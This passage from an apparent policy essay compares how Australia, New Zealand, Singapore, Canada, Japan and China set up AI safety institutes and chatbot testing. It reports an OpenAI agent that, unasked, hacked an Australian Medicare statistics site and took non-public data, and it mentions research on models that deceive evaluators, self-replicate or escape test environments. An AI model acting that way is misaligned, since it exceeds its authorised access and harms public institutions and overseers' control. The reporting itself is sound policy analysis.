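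Local pressure fits the timing better. Campaigners had been asking for an institute since 2023, and in March 2025 hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens repeated the request, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, also wanted one. Before winning that year's election, Labor promised an institute, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025).

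The EIN Presswire release came from the campaigners, who unsurprisingly credited their own work for the government's decision. Still, they had publicly asked for this particular body before the government agreed to it, and the record does not show a similar request in Britain in 2023. The release also cites a University of Queensland survey in which 90 per cent said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute studying its risks. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the figure is better evidence of what politicians could safely promise than of what voters cared about most.

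The institute also helped the government justify regulating less. On the day it published the budget, the government abandoned plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and said that existing laws, with the institute's help, would be enough. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) calls this a major reversal. Labor had promised the institute months earlier, so ministers did not invent it to justify the change.

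Canada and Japan also have institutes and little binding law. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers. As in Britain, ministers could respond to worries about AI without imposing much on companies. This suits governments that want to be seen to act as well as those that want to understand AI before regulating it.

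### An AI agent in a Medicare website

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked the Medicare site and took both public and non-public data, but found no patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the break-in to climbing a fence that was not very high, and said it worried him because nobody had asked the agent to do it (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026)).

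OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

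The government closed the website, set up a taskforce and ordered a review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to keep their models secure at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. The regulator could fine companies that refused. The law firm notes that the government has not yet decided which models the rules will cover or when they will start.

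Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. Australia's arrangement would then be close to the European one. The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm, for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing damage.

The government had already planned this legislation when it learned of the breach. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised in *AI in Australia's interests* to put national AI standards into law early in 2027. Those standards mostly covered data centres' use of electricity and water and the protection of artists' work, with safety priorities to follow within weeks. The breach is the most likely reason the government proposed compulsory evaluation of frontier models less than a year after dropping mandatory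 guardrails.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also presents the regulator as a response to the incident. Australians were already worried about AI before the news broke. In an August poll, 44 per cent saw it as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The breach gave worried Australians a company to blame and a familiar victim in Medicare, one of the country's most trusted institutions.

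The incident supports public testing less than it seems to, though, because an evaluation just before release would have come too late, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face. The proposed duties to secure models during development and to report incidents address the problem more directly. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, but it was apologising at the time and could not easily have objected.

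The institute's budget also predates this job. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports calls for more money and staff after the breach. OpenAI has said it is spending more than US$500,000 a day on computer-assisted checks for similar incidents, which adds up to the institute's average yearly budget about every ten days.

### Access to models from abroad

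In June 2026, American export controls on Anthropic's models cut off Australian researchers and companies too. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* cited this as a reason for Australia to have its own AI. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects foreign intelligence and defends government networks, told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency could use the most advanced models only through a digital connection to the United States, and that it was learning about AI agents that escaped their limits largely from the news and voluntary conversations.

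Australian officials proposed persuading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* reports that officials thought this would give the government "access and influence", and that the agency's head suggested the companies could have to provide early access for testing. Australia has no leading developer of its own, so it would try to attract part of one's operations and then use Australian law to get access. Australia's institute has already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley, and officials hoped that training models locally would bring back more.

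National security played only a small part in the founding of the institute, when ministers put the institute in the industry department and left the most serious threats to other agencies. National security became more important later, as it did in Britain.

### New Zealand, where voters worry too

New Zealand is a useful comparison because it resembles Australia in most respects, including its wealth, its democracy and its intelligence ties with Britain and the United States. Its people are at least as uneasy about AI as Australians are. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 81 per cent of New Zealanders thought AI needed regulation, and only 23 per cent thought existing safeguards were enough. Yet the government's AI strategy of July 2025 created no testing body. It favoured light regulation and aimed mainly to get more businesses to use AI.

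Public concern was evidently not enough to lead New Zealand to create an institute. The country was not at the Bletchley summit, and at the Seoul summit it signed a broader ministerial statement but not the one that led to the network. Its officials therefore had less contact with the people building institutes elsewhere, which is consistent with the imitation explanation. Its governing parties, unlike Australia's, had also not promised an institute.

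New Zealand is only one case, and its small population may matter more than any of this. A country of five million might sensibly rely on Australian or British tests, just as many small countries accept other countries' judgements on medicines. But Singapore has only about six million people, and it funded a centre. Singapore saw trustworthy AI as an industry it could compete in, while New Zealand's strategy focused on using AI that others had built.

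### Can AI users stand in for developers?

The developer-needs explanation seems to fail in these four countries, since the developers who would benefit most are American, but a defender could reply that other local businesses need testing in the same way. Australia's *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that the country ranked third in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude per person and attracted more data centre investment in 2024 than any country except the United States. Singapore has testing firms that want work and exporters who want foreign customers to trust their products, as the American meatpackers did when they wanted inspection for their exports.

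Applied this broadly, the explanation may become impossible to refute. Every rich country has businesses that use AI, so any testing body would count as evidence for it. Union support could count too, since union members use AI at work and unions welcomed the Australian institute as a way to scrutinise models "often developed overseas" (techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*). New Zealand would be a counterexample, but a defender could always answer that its businesses did not need testing enough.

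The broader version is worth keeping only if it specifies a particular group in advance, and the evidence shows that the group asked for testing before the government agreed to pay and got a service suited to its needs. Australia's Business Council asked for an institute, but the government set up a body to advise ministers and regulators, with no obvious service for the council's members. Singapore's AI Verify and Moonshot are plainly useful to companies, but the government seems to have acted first. It built AI Verify in 2022, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM joined the foundation that oversees it a year later.

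Canada is the hardest case for the stretched version of the argument because it has its own developer, Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. To help Cohere, the government promised it up to C$240 million for computing power in December 2024, almost five times the institute's five-year budget.

Governments may fund testing because they want hesitant people and businesses to use AI, whoever makes it. It would be clearer to treat this as a separate explanation. If it is correct, we should find that economic ministries run the testing bodies, much of the work concerns ordinary products, and the results reach the people who buy them. Australia's department gave this reason openly, and Singapore's tools and Japan's guides fit it well. Canada's institute fits worst because, although it belongs to the industry ministry, more than half its money goes to academic research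 that few buyers of AI will read.

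## China's testing bodies

Unlike those four countries, China makes companies test a chatbot before offering it to the public. These tests mostly concern what the chatbot may say. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. It represents China abroad, does not test models itself, and has little to do with the compulsory tests.

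### Registering a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued interim rules for generative AI in July 2023. A company must assess and register a service before offering it to the public in mainland China if the service could shape public opinion or help people mobilise. A model that only the developer's staff use needs no registration, however capable it is.

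The system was at first close to licensing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recalled in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and dealt with the first applications. Approval later became more like registration, although companies still have to submit a long series of tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 registered services at the end of 2024. Six months later there were 439, and local offices had recorded another 233 products that run on registered models (MLex, 2025).

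Companies now test against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One group covers offences against "core socialist values", such as pornography and calls to overthrow the political system. The other four cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

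At least 96 per cent of the training material must count as safe, according to the news agency 24.KG's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Testers then ask harmless questions, including some about Chinese politics and history, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

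The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside firm. This option was already in an early draft, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Officials also test some chatbots directly by asking them questions, and they can inspect training data and algorithms. As in the European Union, developers pay for most of the testing and the state checks it.

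In Chinese, the same word means both safety and security, and the standards use it even more broadly. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data, defines it to cover physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Communist Party, according to a note by CSET's translators. A chatbot could lose marks for dangerous medical advice or for an honest answer about the Tiananmen Square protests. According to Sheehan, companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content.

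The public sees few test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 per cent (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Only nine models had results by launch. Companies may have tested many of the others privately, but SemiAnalysis also found that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require a developer to assess its model's capabilities. The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) had earlier argued that China's AI laws gave the public little protection and mainly signalled to the industry that the government wanted it to grow.

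### An institute without a laboratory

The fullest account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The people behind the association already had influence in Beijing and contacts abroad. They included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao and Xue had publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

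At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have an institute modelled on the British and American ones. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began to compete for the role, and some put up websites that claimed to represent China's institute. Eventually, a network was formed that most of the plausible candidates could join. Its founding members are two universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and six research institutes and think tanks, two of which belong to the industry ministry.

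With a network, the government did not have to choose one institution over the others, and ministers could decide later who, if anyone, should test frontier models for the state. There was also less need for a new laboratory because existing bodies already did much of the work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) had found three that together covered evaluation, standards and international cooperation, and all three joined the network. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among several institutions.

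In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. It used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supported it. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

The association has become busier since then. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports in its newsletter *Special Edition* that the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference in July 2025. A year later, more than 70 people from China and abroad attended the association's closed-door workshop on evaluation and standards, where Yao described his Tsinghua team's work on automated tests of frontier models. The Institute for AI International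 Governance (2026), a Tsinghua body that co-hosted the workshop, still calls the association a platform for dialogue and cooperation, and the tests presented there came from the association's members.

### State-backed tests of dangerous abilities

Of those members, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does work most like the UK institute's. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested whether Chinese and foreign models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers, and concluded that none had crossed the laboratory's red lines. In 2026 they studied persuasion, deception, self-replication and agents that expand their own memory and tools. They found that bad examples in as little as 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. The laboratory also builds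 its own models, so it is less independent of developers than the UK institute.

The industry ministry's think tank CAICT runs a more regular programme. In July 2025 it published results from tests, mostly about coding, of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

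Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests and can receive a certificate. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer can therefore advertise a good result with little risk that a bad one will be published under its name.

In July 2026 another centre under the same ministry began recruiting companies to help build a new benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six headings: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so it will probably do more to help companies comply with existing rules than to test whether a model can design a virus.

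The regulator's 2024 safety framework warned that AI might one day copy itself and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The third version, from September 2026, lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks. But the framework is guidance, and no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a model during its development (The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*). China has begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*), which could eventually bring some of these risks under binding rules.

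It is unclear who would enforce such tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes responsibilities divided among China's internet regulator, several ministries, the police and the army, and compares this to the rivalry among American agencies. Sheehan is more optimistic. He thinks China could extend its registration system to cover a new threat such as AI hacking about as smoothly as any country could, because the officials and procedures are already in place.

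### Control, approval and a seat abroad

The Party's wish to control information explains registration best. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, largely for this purpose. It extended the same approach to chatbots before Britain set up its institute, so it was not following Britain's example. Whether a service must register also depends on its influence over the public. A government worried mainly about weapons or hacking would more likely have started with the most capable models, as the EU did.

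Market failure can explain the tests for discrimination and privacy violations, since users cannot easily check for these themselves. It does not explain the political tests well, because officials mostly want those tests to protect the Party's authority. If a threat to that authority counted as a harm to outsiders, any form of censorship would count as correcting a market failure.

Developers influenced the details of the rules. The final rules of 2023 were milder than the draft and gave development the same weight as safety, and Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the later standard, according to 24.KG's summary. Approval is valuable to companies because it gives them access to the Chinese market, but they need it only because the state forbids them to launch without it, and the first round delayed their products by months. The developer-needs explanation fits CAICT's voluntary certificates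 and anonymous results much better than it fits mandatory approval.

Chinese developers might also want official tests to reassure foreign customers, especially since the American centre has published unfavourable assessments of their models. But few of them publish safety results, so they evidently don't expect such results to win many sales. That may change, because on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the ministry also required companies to register such exports in the meantime. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

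China's draft export controls would restrict some models partly according to whether they rank among the world's top ten on measures that include performance and safety (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026), so officials would need a way to determine the rankings. Tencent and Moonshot have already begun to adapt by reducing the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If the controls become law, developers could want a state test that helps them get permission to export.

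None of this explains the association, which does not issue approvals or certifications. Experts clearly mattered more in its case. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces how concern about catastrophic risks spread from China's elite scientists to its top policy circles, and in July 2024 the Party called for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe. Yao, Xue and Fu had the standing to turn that concern into an organisation. Interviews may slightly overstate their role, since founders tend to remember their own part best, but their earlier warnings are on the public record.

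The experts' influence does not explain why the government went along with them. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted to take part in international discussions, and the evidence supports them. The international network of institutes had begun without China in 2024, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association as a bid to join such discussions. Its founders launched it in Paris, on the sidelines of a summit that other governments' institutes attended. The association gave the experts a platform and gave the state representation abroad at almost no cost. If leaders in Beijing had mostly wanted to know what frontier models could do, they would presumably have given it staff and a budget.

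### Testing without elections or campaigns

Chinese voters cannot replace the national government, and the Party does not tolerate independent campaigns like ControlAI's in Britain. People may still worry about AI. In March 2026 the security ministry's guide to using OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI. The Party may well act early to avoid public anger. But it treats organised public pressure as a danger in its registration rules, which single out services that could help people mobilise.

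China's example therefore shows that a state can test AI, make testing compulsory or set up something like a safety institute without organised public demand. Such demand may still have had an effect elsewhere, so the influence of Australia's campaigners, for example, has to be judged on Australian evidence.

The registration system is stronger evidence on this point than the association, whose founders borrowed the idea from Britain and the United States. If voters had pushed for the British and American institutes, public demand would have influenced China indirectly. There is little sign that they did, at least in 2023, but a copied institution is always weaker evidence than an original one of what a government would have done by itself.

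China requires testing mainly because the state wants to control what people read, so a legal duty to test is not necessarily evidence of market failure or public demand. This also makes compulsory testing in other countries harder to interpret. The European Parliament's 2023 demand for evaluations is therefore better evidence of public influence than the powers the AI Office eventually received.
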